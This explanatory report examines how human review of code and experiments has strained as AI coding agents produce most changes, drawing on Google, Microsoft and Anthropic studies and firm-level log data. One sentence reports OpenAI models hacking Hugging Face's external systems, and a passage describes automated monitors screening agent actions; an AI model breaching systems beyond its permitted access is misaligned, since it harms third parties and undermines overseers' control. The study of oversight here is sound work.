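# Limits of human review of AI-generated code and experimental output

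## What does it mean to review code and experiments?

In code review, someone or something other than the author examines a proposed change to a program before it is added to the shared code. In 1976 Fagan formalised an early version, the code inspection, in which a group met and went through the code line by line. Most organisations have since moved to a lighter process in which the author posts the change in a web tool and a colleague reads it when time allows. Research groups need a similar check on their experiments, but the reviewer has to judge a claim about the world as well as a program.

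Code review and the review of experiments both developed when people wrote the code and ran the experiments. At some companies, AI models now do much of this work, while the people who check the results have the same working hours as before. The models often work as coding agents, which are AI systems that take a task described in words, then edit files, run programs and submit changes by themselves.

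### A change, from task to release

A change begins with a task. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a junior engineer who has to repair an export button that has stopped working. The author of the change, who may be a person or a coding agent, finds the fault in the codebase (the shared body of code) and edits the files. A comparison tool lists every line added, removed or altered, and engineers call this list the diff. The author submits the diff with a short description of what changed and why. This submission is called a pull request, though some companies call it a merge request and others call the whole submission a diff.

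Automated tests usually run next. A test is a small program that runs the changed code on a known input and compares the output with the expected one. For the export button, a test might export a table of three rows and check that the file has three rows. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that Google runs such tests before a change can enter the codebase, and that a developer must explicitly override a failed test to go ahead. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, so the three-row test would pass even if the repaired button garbled every accented name.

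A reviewer then reads the diff. In the process Google describes in a book chapter on its engineering practice, the reviewer comments on particular lines, and the author revises the code or replies. This exchange may repeat several times. The reviewer finally marks the change "looks good to me", vouching that the code does what its author claims and that another engineer can understand it. Google also requires approval from an owner of that part of the codebase, who judges whether the change belongs there, and from an engineer with a company qualification in the programming language, who judges the code's style. One person often fills all these roles.

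Merging the change adds it to the shared code, where colleagues start to build on it, and releasing it delivers a version of the program that contains it to users. A fault the reviewer misses may still be found after the merge or the release, but by then it usually takes longer to fix.

### What code review is for

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft, and 44% named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. Another 39% named code improvement, such as making code more readable or removing unused code. But when Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 comments from Microsoft's review tool, they found that 14% concerned defects, about half the share that concerned improvements. Comment counts don't measure value, since a single comment may prevent a serious failure, but they suggest that reviewers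 spend much of their effort on something other than bugs.

Part of that effort goes into design, because a change can work and still be badly designed. Suppose the author repaired the export button by copying the export code from another page. The button would work, but an engineer who later found a fault in that code would have to fix it in both places. According to Google, owners check for such problems by asking whether the code will be hard to maintain, whether it adds to technical debt (the future work that a shortcut creates) and whether the team has the expertise to look after it.

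Review also spreads knowledge of the code. The early employee who introduced code review at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that the main motive was to make developers write code that other developers could understand. The employee also wanted more than one person to know each piece of code, so that the knowledge would stay in the company when people left. Google's chapter likewise ranks comprehensibility above catching errors among the benefits of review.

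Finally, review assigns responsibility. An approval puts a second name beside the author's, and managers at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird that nobody should be able to alter the code "secretly". Developers seem to care about this now that models can review too. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026), a newsletter from a company that sells productivity measurement to software teams, reports that developers want AI to flag risky changes but not to merge them or take final accountability.

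A machine reviewer serves some of these purposes better than others. A model that finds a defect has done that part of the job as well as a person who finds it. But no colleague learns how the code works from the model's reading, and it is much less clear who is answerable when the model approves the code.

### An experiment, from hypothesis to conclusion

A machine-learning experiment starts from a hypothesis, a statement that the result could show to be false. Somebody writes code to test the hypothesis, and the run executes that code, which uses computing power. A measurement reduces the output to a number. The conclusion is a claim about what the number implies for the hypothesis.

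Anthropic reported a case in April 2026. The company gave a group of Claude-powered agents (nine of them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*) an open problem in AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? A hypothesis in such a project might be that a certain way of training the strong model under the weak one's supervision brings out more of the strong model's ability. The measurement uses two reference points. The floor is the score of the weak supervisor on its own, and the ceiling is the score of the strong model after training on correct answers. The result is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

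share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 60 and the ceiling is 80, a method that scores 75 recovers 15 of the 20 points between them, or 75% of the gap. Two human researchers recovered roughly 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

Before believing a figure like that, a reviewer would have to check for faults that produce no error message. The following could arise in any project of this kind, though Anthropic reports none of them here. The code might let a few correct answers slip into training data that should hold only the weak model's answers, which would raise the score. An agent might run fifty variants and report the best, which may have scored highest by luck alone. Either fault can produce a false positive, a result that looks like a real effect but is not one. The measurement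 might also be wrong. If somebody sets the floor in the example at 50 when it should be 60, the same score of 75 becomes a recovery of 83%.

Reviewers need to check the conclusion separately, even when everything before it is sound. Anthropic adds that the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. So the 97% supports a claim about the setting the agents worked in, and a broader claim would need further experiments.

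Another of Anthropic's measurements is just as easy to overinterpret. Anthropic gives each new model the same exercise, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run faster while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be taken as a real-world training speed-up. Comparisons between models on the same exercise are more reliable.

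A reviewer of an experiment therefore has to examine every link, because one link can be sound and the next one faulty. Tests help less here than they do with an export button, where somebody could write down the right output beforehand. Nobody can do that for the main result of an experiment, or there would be little reason to run it.

### Review capacity, and three questions about a review

Review capacity is the number of changes or results that the available reviewers can examine to a stated standard in a given time. Sadowski and colleagues measured code review at Google before coding agents existed. The median developer reviewed 4 changes a week, and the median change modified 24 lines. In a separate sample of five weeks in late 2016, developers spent a median of 2.6 hours a week reviewing. Dividing these medians gives roughly 40 minutes per change, an imprecise estimate because they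 come from different periods.

The stated standard is an important part of that definition because it affects how many changes a team can review. Ten reviewers with three hours each per week have 30 hours in total. They can review 45 changes a week at 40 minutes each, 15 if the standard requires two hours of study per change, and 360 if it requires only a five-minute glance. Readers therefore learn little from a company's count of reviewed changes unless the company also reports how its staff reviewed them.

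For any review, it helps to ask whether anyone looked at the change, whether that person understood it, and whether the change is correct.

We can partly answer the first question from software logs, which record who opened the diff, who commented and who approved. A substantive review is a human review with at least one written comment, and a silent approval is a human approval with no written comment. Silent approvals are not new. Most changes at Google in the years that Sadowski and colleagues studied were small and drew no comment beyond the permission to merge. A silent approval may follow a careful reading of a simple fix or hardly any reading, and the log looks much the same in both cases. Automated review, in which an AI model or other program comments on a change, approves it or blocks it, also leaves a record, but that record cannot show that any person looked at the change.

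A reviewer's understanding is harder to observe. According to an online textbook chapter, also titled *Modern Code Review*, the reviewer must hold in mind the existing system, the proposed change and an ideal solution at once. In the Microsoft survey, 91% of respondents said unfamiliar files take them longer to review. They also rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding, so a hurried reviewer is likely to lose the ability to find defects before the ability to comment on style.

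A reviewer can fully understand a change and still approve it when it is wrong, for instance because both reviewer and author have misread what the customer needs. Code that nobody on the team understands can also be correct, and the lack of understanding becomes a problem only when somebody has to change it.

### How much code machines now write

Anthropic says that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts only lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative, partly because the lines not attributed to Claude include auto-generated code that no person wrote.

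Pichai (2026), Google's chief executive, said in *Cloud Next ‘26* on 22 April that 75% of all new code at the company was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. Fortune (2024) reported that he had put the share at more than a quarter in October 2024. Pichai does not explain how Google calculates the figure, so it is unclear whether a line that a model drafted and an engineer rewrote counts as AI-generated. His statement that engineers approved the code addresses only the first of the three questions, whether anyone looked at it.

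Both companies are reporting on themselves, and both sell the models in question. Lines of code also measure quantity, so a model that uses forty lines where an engineer would need ten raises the machine-written share without doing more work. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

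Counts of pull requests give lower shares. Coding agents opened more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied more than 700 software companies and found agents responsible for 10.8% of merge requests as of March 2026. These figures cover different populations, and a model may have written every line of a pull request that an engineer opened. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) concludes that the industry-wide share remains unmeasured, which seems right.

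Even with that uncertainty, the companies furthest along have reason to worry about checking. In June 2026 Anthropic raised two questions about it. The first is whether people can review code as fast as models generate it. If they cannot, human review becomes the bottleneck that limits the whole process's output, and Anthropic says this has already begun to happen in its own organisation. Models can also run experiments using almost no human time, though they still need computing power, so the second question is "Which of these experiments is worth running?" Answering it takes research judgment, often called research taste, which is skill in choosing problems and experiments, deciding which results to trust and knowing when to stop. Anthropic counts this among the things that people, for now, still do better than its models.

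## What do people still do when machines write the code and run the experiments?

At companies that use coding agents heavily, people are moving from writing code to reviewing it. Anthropic expects them to move next to choosing goals. The company's June 2026 essay predicts that people will stop writing code once models write it as well as they do. By that June, many Anthropic staff thought models already wrote code about as well as people, though not everyone agreed.

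### From writing to reviewing to choosing goals

Until 2023, Anthropic engineers worked much as engineers did elsewhere. An engineer asked to repair an export button would search the codebase for the fault, type the fix, run the tests and ask a colleague to review the result. Early chatbots changed this only a little, since engineers used them for short snippets that they copied into a text editor.

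An engineer using a coding agent now describes the task, reads what comes back and asks for corrections. One employee told Anthropic they hadn't written any code for about five months. In another case from the essay, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days. An engineer in this position still has to decide whether Claude's explanation is right.

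There can also be too much work for one person to read. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors, which the engineer overseeing it estimated would have taken a person four years. At 40 minutes per change, the rough figure for Google before coding agents, reading 800 fixes would take more than 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. An engineer without that much time has to supervise in another way, such as reading a sample of the fixes or checking whether the errors stop.

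According to Anthropic, Claude can now work out the method when a person supplies the goal, but it is still much worse than people at choosing the goal. Anthropic gives the job of choosing goals to its most senior staff. A new employee might fix a broken button, a more experienced one might design an investigation into why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior decide what the team should build next quarter.

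When machines write the code and run the experiments, researchers mostly contribute research judgment. In Anthropic's experiment on weak models supervising strong ones, people set the problem and the scoring, then the agents designed every experiment. Models are also getting better at choosing the next step in an investigation, so people may not keep all of this work.

Anthropic argues that people could direct far more work than before even if models never acquire good research judgment. It reasons that setting direction is less than a tenth of the work, so a researcher who hands over the rest can run many more projects. But that researcher also has more results to judge, so some of the time saved goes back into checking. How much depends on how hard each result is to check.

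### What reviewers do now, and what authors leave to them

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed account of code review at one large software company. The paper does not name the company, although three of its four authors work at Microsoft and the fourth did the research during an internship there. The researchers interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads. In July and August 2026 they also surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on a change, and used 2,590 responses, about 9% of those they invited.

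In the survey, developers who had worked before AI-assisted coding compared their reviewing then and now. Most of the comparisons below each had 242 to 322 respondents, because each person saw only some of the questions. The remaining respondents chose the neutral answer.

| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | Agree, or more | Disagree, or less |
|---|---|---|
| My review has shifted toward design and intent | 71% | 14% |
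| Keeping up with the volume of review is difficult | 56% | 22% |
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| I reviewed less thoroughly than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |
| The author's revisions did not address my comments | 24% | 31% |

The interviews suggest two reasons why reviewers now focus more on design and intent. Some trust AI tools to find small faults, which frees them to think about larger questions. Others have too many changes to read closely, so they can only look at the larger questions. The 71% includes both groups. The first group may be giving better reviews than before, but the second is probably missing defects.

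Reviewers also spend more effort working out whether a change solves the right problem; 56% said so and 15% disagreed. One interviewee said that models tend to add code that nobody needs yet. When he asks authors whether they meant to include it, they often say no. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found practitioners describing the same difficulty. A reviewer normally checks code against what its author intended, but if nobody formed an intention, the reviewer has to reconstruct one from the code.

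Authors who do not take charge of their AI-written changes pass work on to the reviewer. Suppose an AI-written fix to an export button leaves out empty rows. If the author never read the code, the reviewer has to investigate a choice that someone who wrote it could explain in a sentence. One interviewee told Newman and colleagues that authors answer questions about their code with "AI just did this and I left it like that." Another had tried to coach an author's agent through review comments, but the agent still could not do the work properly. He felt that responsibility had shifted entirely from authors to reviewers.

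The survey supports only part of this complaint. Respondents more often met authors who could not explain their changes, but less often met authors who ignored their comments or disrespected their time. Newman and colleagues suggest that the interviewees saw more trouble because they review more than most developers. Some of them also work on old codebases, where AI tools make more mistakes. The complaint probably reflects the busiest reviewers' experience better than the whole company's.

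Descriptions of code changes have improved, even though more authors cannot explain their changes. One interviewee suggested that AI has increased the number of changes that come with a description. If so, a clear description is now weaker evidence that the author understands the change.

Reviewers use AI too. Of all respondents, 82% had personally used it for review, most often to understand a change before judging it. Among those who answered questions about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. But people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume, possibly because overloaded reviewers are the ones who turn to AI. One respondent realised he could spend eight hours a day on review, so he built an agent that reviews many changes and ranks its comments in a report. He then goes through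 the comments one by one.

The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review, compared with 2.6 hours at Google in 2016. The comparison is rough because the companies differ and the newer survey reached only people who had recently commented on a change. Still, the difference fits the shift of labour from coding to review that Chen and Stratton found across many companies.

When Newman and colleagues asked developers what helped most, they favoured measures that shift work back to the code's author. Their top choice was expecting authors to review their own changes before submitting them, either by hand or with an AI tool. Their second was giving reviewers more context on what the author intended. These findings reflect developers' opinions, and Newman and colleagues caution that a practice people find helpful may not lead to better reviews.

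### How far delegation has gone

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduces the R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement.

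Most of Anthropic's work falls at two levels near the top of the scale. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI can perform large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the measured work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the August work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at AL3. None had reached AL5, at which an AI system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy the solution.

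When an engineer asks Claude to find out why a training run is slow, then supervises while Claude investigates and fixes it, the work is AL4. If the engineer directs each step, the work is AL3, even if Claude writes every line of code. This is why Claude can write more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code but lead only 26% of its research and development.

The rise since February is large, but the 26% is approximate. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. If a model tends to overrate other models' contributions, the index will be too high. A change in how staff write about their work could also shift it.

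People read little when they supervise agents at this scale. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. According to Mint, one automated monitor examines every action before an agent carries it out, and another flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People receive about 50 of the most serious cases. The monitors look for harmful behaviour, so they could both miss an agent that runs an experiment honestly but draws the wrong conclusion.

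OpenAI said it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the external systems of Hugging Face, a startup. The company wrote this in an early September 2026 post about its efforts to automate research, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic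 in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Can people judge code they no longer write?

Each of these arrangements needs a person who can recognise a wrong answer. Most of today's reviewers learned to do that by writing code, and they may lose the skill if they stop. A team can also lose its knowledge of a particular system, even if everyone on it still reads code fluently.

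The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey calls this second loss cognitive debt. Unlike technical debt, which is a problem in the code, cognitive debt is the loss of a team's shared understanding of its system. Suppose agents rewrite the export code ten times in a year and every version passes its tests. When a customer reports that the export button drops certain characters, nobody knows whether an earlier version did so on purpose. The team has to study the code before it can fix anything, and so loses time it had saved earlier. Storey uses a related term, intent debt, for missing reasons behind the code.

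An employee told Anthropic that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Several of Newman and colleagues' interviewees did not want to automate review fully because they keep track of the product by reading changes. Among survey respondents, 43% said reviewing had become less useful for maintaining an understanding of the codebase, but 38% disagreed, and the difference was not statistically significant.

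The survey found clearer signs that people learn less from each other. Half of respondents said code review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, while 28% disagreed. Most (62%) said their exchanges with code authors felt less like mentoring. One interviewee described himself as "just a pass through" to the models, since the author's agent reads his advice and the author may not. An essay from the technical publisher O'Reilly reports that Anthropic's late-2025 survey of 132 of its engineers similarly found that mentoring declined as staff took their questions to Claude.

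Weaker mentoring matters most for people who are still learning. Only 8% of the respondents in Newman and colleagues' survey started reviewing code after AI-assisted coding arrived, so the survey provides little evidence about whether newcomers build the same knowledge. Most respondents were experienced developers, who may be relying on skills they learned earlier.

A Harvard Business School study that O'Reilly describes followed 78 workers who used AI for tasks outside their own field. AI helped everyone equally with brainstorming, but people whose skills were far from the field did 13% worse than the experts at carrying out the work, so AI did not fully replace knowledge of the field. The study compares people with different backgrounds, so it doesn't show that an expert who stops practising would fall to the level of a novice.

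There are also reasons to expect less harm. A reviewer who asks a model to explain an unfamiliar file may learn more than one who struggles through it alone, and 79% of respondents who described how they use AI for review said they use it to understand changes. Some of the lost skill may also stop mattering if tools reliably catch wrong conditions and missing checks. But reviewers still need to notice when a change would damage another part of the system. One interviewee recalled an AI-written fix that solved its problem but broke the way nearly everyone views their mail, and his team noticed only after merging it.

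### Direction as a skill of its own

Some developers think people should focus on a different skill, specifying what the code should do. An engineering manager told Newman and colleagues that he wants his team to treat the design document, rather than the code, as their "baby". He asks authors to write down the design and why they chose it, and to keep that plan with the change. For the export button, a plan might require that names keep their accents and empty rows stay. A reviewer could then check the code against those requirements.

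People can practise this and learn from the results. If an agent follows the plan and still produces the wrong thing, whoever wrote the plan can find out what it left out. Teams do something similar when they turn their unwritten conventions into instructions for AI reviewers. One interviewee said his team's reviews were improving because people kept correcting those instructions. The O'Reilly essay recommends that engineers write the tests for AI-generated code themselves, especially for unusual cases. It argues that an engineer who can't write the test probably doesn't understand the code well enough to release it.

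It is less clear whether people can learn to direct without first learning to build. On Anthropic's own ladder, employees receive open-ended goals after gaining experience with specified tasks, so its senior staff learned both. An engineer needs to know that exports often garble accents in order to specify that names must keep them, and many engineers learned this by writing an export that garbled them. A newcomer could perhaps learn it by reviewing an agent's failures, if somebody makes time to go through them with the newcomer.

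## Has human review kept up with the growth in code?

Newman and colleagues' survey shows that many developers feel overloaded by review, but it doesn't measure how many changes now go unread. Two large studies of software logs, both revised in November 2026, come closer. In one, a single company's reviewers fell well behind the growth in code, and automated review made up much of the difference. In the other, which covers 655 firms, people put more labour into review, but changes still took much longer to get through it.

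### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for each engineer to merge twice as many pull requests as before with the help of AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

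He and colleagues first had to work out how much of any increase came from AI. They used records from two coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, to find the month each developer started using AI. They measured how each developer's output changed after that month and compared it with the change in coworkers' output over the same period.

Suppose a developer starts using a coding agent in September and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26. A colleague who doesn't use AI goes from 20 to 22 in the same months. The colleague's 10% rise stands for everything that affected the whole company, including pressure from the target itself. Dividing 26 by 22 leaves a rise of about 18% to put down to AI. The researchers' preferred model does this for all developers at once:

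log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of the month + b × (uses AI) + error

A developer's pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using AI, based on a coefficient of 0.11 (a coefficient b multiplies output by e^b). After adding a term for accumulated use to the model, He and colleagues estimated a total gain of 1.46 times by April 2026.

The method assumes that adopters' output would have followed the same trend as their colleagues' if they had not adopted AI. Output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports the assumption but can't prove it. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects, one of which was not statistically significant. He et al. are therefore more confident that AI raised output than about the size of the increase.

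The company reached its target in the tenth month. In April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so reviewers had both more changes and longer ones to read. This suggests that developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

### What happened to review at that company

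The company's developers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025, partly because there were more developers. The number of people reviewing grew only by a factor of 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received substantive review fell from about 39% to about 21%. Automated review covered much of the shortfall. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%, although this figure counts only whether a tool ran, not how accurate it was.

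Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume gives rough counts. The table starts from 100 pull requests in early 2025, a volume that had grown to 310 by April 2026. It assumes the earlier shares and the earlier volume cover the same months.

| What the pull request received | Of 100 in early 2025 | Of 310 in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
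| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People wrote about two thirds more substantive reviews than before. Most of that growth seems to have come from having more reviewers, since the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. The median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew the most, about ninefold (last row).

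The typical reviewer had twice the load and longer changes to read but wrote no more comments, so the average review probably became less thorough. The second row doesn't show how many of those 146 changes somebody understood.

He and colleagues compared pull requests from the same author in the same month, some with the company's "created by AI" label and some without. After the company set its target, the labelled ones were no less likely to receive a human review. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. The researchers adjusted for the size of the change, but labelled changes may be more complex in ways that size doesn't capture. On this evidence, human coverage fell across the company's code, not just for the part that AI wrote. Towards the end of the period, about 90% of pull requests carried the label, which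 left fewer unlabelled ones for comparison.

Merge times at the company fell as a smaller share of changes went through substantive review, and a manager could easily mistake this for faster review. The time within which nine in ten merged pull requests went from first commit to merge peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For pull requests with a substantive review, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the volume grew. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review.

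The evidence on review is weaker than the evidence on output in that He and colleagues could describe the fall in human review coverage at the company but could not compare it with what would have happened without AI. They also regard the company as close to a best case for AI adoption, because it had many new codebases and did not limit spending on AI tools.

### Slower review across 655 firms

Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) applied similar reasoning to whole firms in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. Firms adopted coding agents at different times, so the economists could compare the change at a firm that had just adopted them with the change at firms that had not. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering work, and include code activity on GitHub, tasks tracked in Jira and calendar events. Jellyfish checked the manuscript for proprietary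 information but did not review its scientific content.

The paper has gone through several versions, and the published figures differ. Press reports from October 2026, such as TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* and the UA.News article, describe a version with more than 700 firms and data up to March 2026. Chen and Stratton's revision of 14 November covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, with data up to August 2026. The revised figures below come from *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026), a newsletter in which the software writer Chris Woodruff summarises the revision.

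| Change after a firm adopts coding agents | Version reported in October | Version of 14 November |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | no significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Time from submission | +49% (to merge) | +56.1% (to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

In both versions, code grew much more than finished work, and review became slower. The increases are larger in the later version, perhaps because firms used agents more heavily over the extra five months. The set of firms also changed between versions, so the difference can't be attributed only to what happened in those months.

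In the earlier version, the average time to review and merge rose from 7.03 days before agents to 10.48 days after, according to TechRadar. Woodruff reports that in the revision, the wait for a reviewer rose 59.9% and the time from the start of review to approval rose 58.5%. Part of the second increase probably came from authors making corrections, because the share of pull requests in which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled in the earlier version.

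Review slowed at these firms even though the effort they put into it seems to have kept pace with the growth in code. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Since lines of code rose by 44%, review labour per line hardly changed, if we take both estimates at face value.

When Jellyfish, the data provider, presented a preliminary version of the paper, based on 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, it instead reported that pull requests were moving faster, both in its data and in conversations with customers. That version already found no significant increase in features shipped. The later emphasis on review may reflect the spread of agents, which can submit whole changes. Chen and Stratton attribute the review bottleneck to agents, not to the earlier assistants that helped developers write code line by line.

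Chen and Stratton's working paper has not been peer reviewed. Woodruff also points out that firms that pay to monitor their engineering work may be more disciplined about review than most.

### What vendors report about waiting times

Companies that sell engineering tools have published their own figures, most of which also show longer waits. Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics, studied more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams in 2025. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Faros AI's finding that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests but had 91% higher review time. Their average pull request was also 154% larger, which could explain much of the extra time.

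LinearB, another analytics vendor, examined 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations for its 2026 benchmark. The Finnish technology site ETN reports in *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* that changes from AI agents waited more than five times as long for review as other changes. In the best-performing organisations, 79% of the agents' pull requests were merged within 30 days, compared with 92% of those from people. In weaker organisations, only 37% of the agents' pull requests were merged within that time.

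The fivefold difference in LinearB's figures is far larger than the one at the company He and colleagues studied, where AI-labelled pull requests waited only about 15% longer for a first human review. At that company a developer was responsible for each labelled change, and the researchers compared it with the same developer's other changes, adjusting for size. LinearB's figure is for agents' changes, which may have no clear owner, as ETN notes. If nobody at a firm feels responsible for an agent's pull request, nobody presses a reviewer to look at it, so a long wait may reflect the lack of an owner more than how busy the reviewers are.

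GitLab surveyed 1,528 practitioners, and IT Brew reports that 85% agreed AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. Faros AI, LinearB and GitLab all sell products that promise to help with review, so their numbers warrant more caution than those of the academic studies. Faros AI's comparison is also weakened by the possibility that teams that adopt AI heavily already differed from other teams.

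### Why one study finds thinner review and the other slower review

Both studies found that substantive reviews took longer than before, but they differ on how many changes received one. He and colleagues found that the share fell by almost half, whereas Woodruff reads Chen and Stratton's results as evidence that the typical firm reviews more rigorously. Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams respond to a large increase in code by rubber-stamping it, but he withdrew the claim after reading the revised paper.

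Some of this disagreement may come from the measures used. Chen and Stratton report the average number of comments per pull request, which can rise even as the share of pull requests that receive any comments falls. Suppose ten pull requests each receive two comments. If, a year later, five of every ten receive six comments each and the other five receive none, the average has risen from two to three, but the share receiving any comments has fallen by half.

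The average is also harder to interpret because AI tools write some of the comments. In the version reported in October, AI agents wrote 23.3% of all review comments as of March 2026. Suppose a firm had 100 review comments before adopting agents, all from people, and 135 on the same number of pull requests afterwards. If AI wrote 23.3% of the 135, people wrote about 104, so nearly all of the increase came from AI. This example is illustrative, because the two percentages describe different periods and groups of firms, and neither UA.News nor Woodruff separates human comments from AI comments in the average. Still, it shows why a rise in comments is weak evidence of deeper human review, for which the rise in review labour is better evidence.

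Company policy is another likely cause. The company in He and colleagues' study had a target that counted merged pull requests, so any review that delayed a merge made the target harder to reach. The company later let some changes merge with only an AI review. At least one firm in Chen and Stratton's research tightened review instead. An engineer there, one of 21 people they interviewed, said the firm began requiring a senior engineer to approve any AI-generated code after such code caused outages.

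The growth in pull requests also differed. A firm whose pull requests rise by 36% can cope by moving some people from coding to review, as Chen and Stratton observed. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests rose by 210%. About 90% of its pull requests carried the AI label by the end, while agents accounted for only about a tenth across Chen and Stratton's firms. The two shares measure different things, but the single company had clearly gone further in using AI than the typical firm in the larger sample. Other firms might follow it as their volume grows, or they might hire and reassign reviewers early enough to avoid doing so.

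Whether a firm adopts AI review tools seems to matter less than whether it lets them replace human review. By August 2026, 79.1% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's study had adopted such tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub's report that its Copilot tool had carried out more than 60 million reviews, a tenfold increase in under a year. A firm can add an AI reviewer without dropping any human reviews. Human review coverage falls when people treat the AI's review as a reason to skip their own, or when the firm's rules let them skip it.

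Chen and Stratton could use their records of code activity at hundreds of firms to test whether the choice of measure explains the disagreement, by checking whether the share of pull requests with a human comment fell at each firm. They could also sort firms by how fast their pull requests grew, to see whether review declines above a certain growth rate, or compare firms before and after they adopted AI review tools.

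Policy is harder to test because, as He and colleagues acknowledge, data from a single company can't isolate the effect of a rule that applied to all of its developers. Comparing firms would require data on who was allowed to approve what, which the code logs show only indirectly. Until someone collects that data, policy remains a plausible explanation that fits the results of both studies but hasn't been tested in either.

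### The pressure to speed up review

Chen and Stratton also used their economic model to project software output to 2031. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, to about 2.8 times the level in the slower scenario.

These figures come from simulations, not forecasts, and are less certain than their precision suggests. They depend on how quickly coding tools improve over five years and how far extra code can make up for a shortage of review. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) independently estimates that AI and human effort are poor substitutes for each other in software production. This supports the general idea that the slower human stages limit the gains, but not any particular number for 2031.

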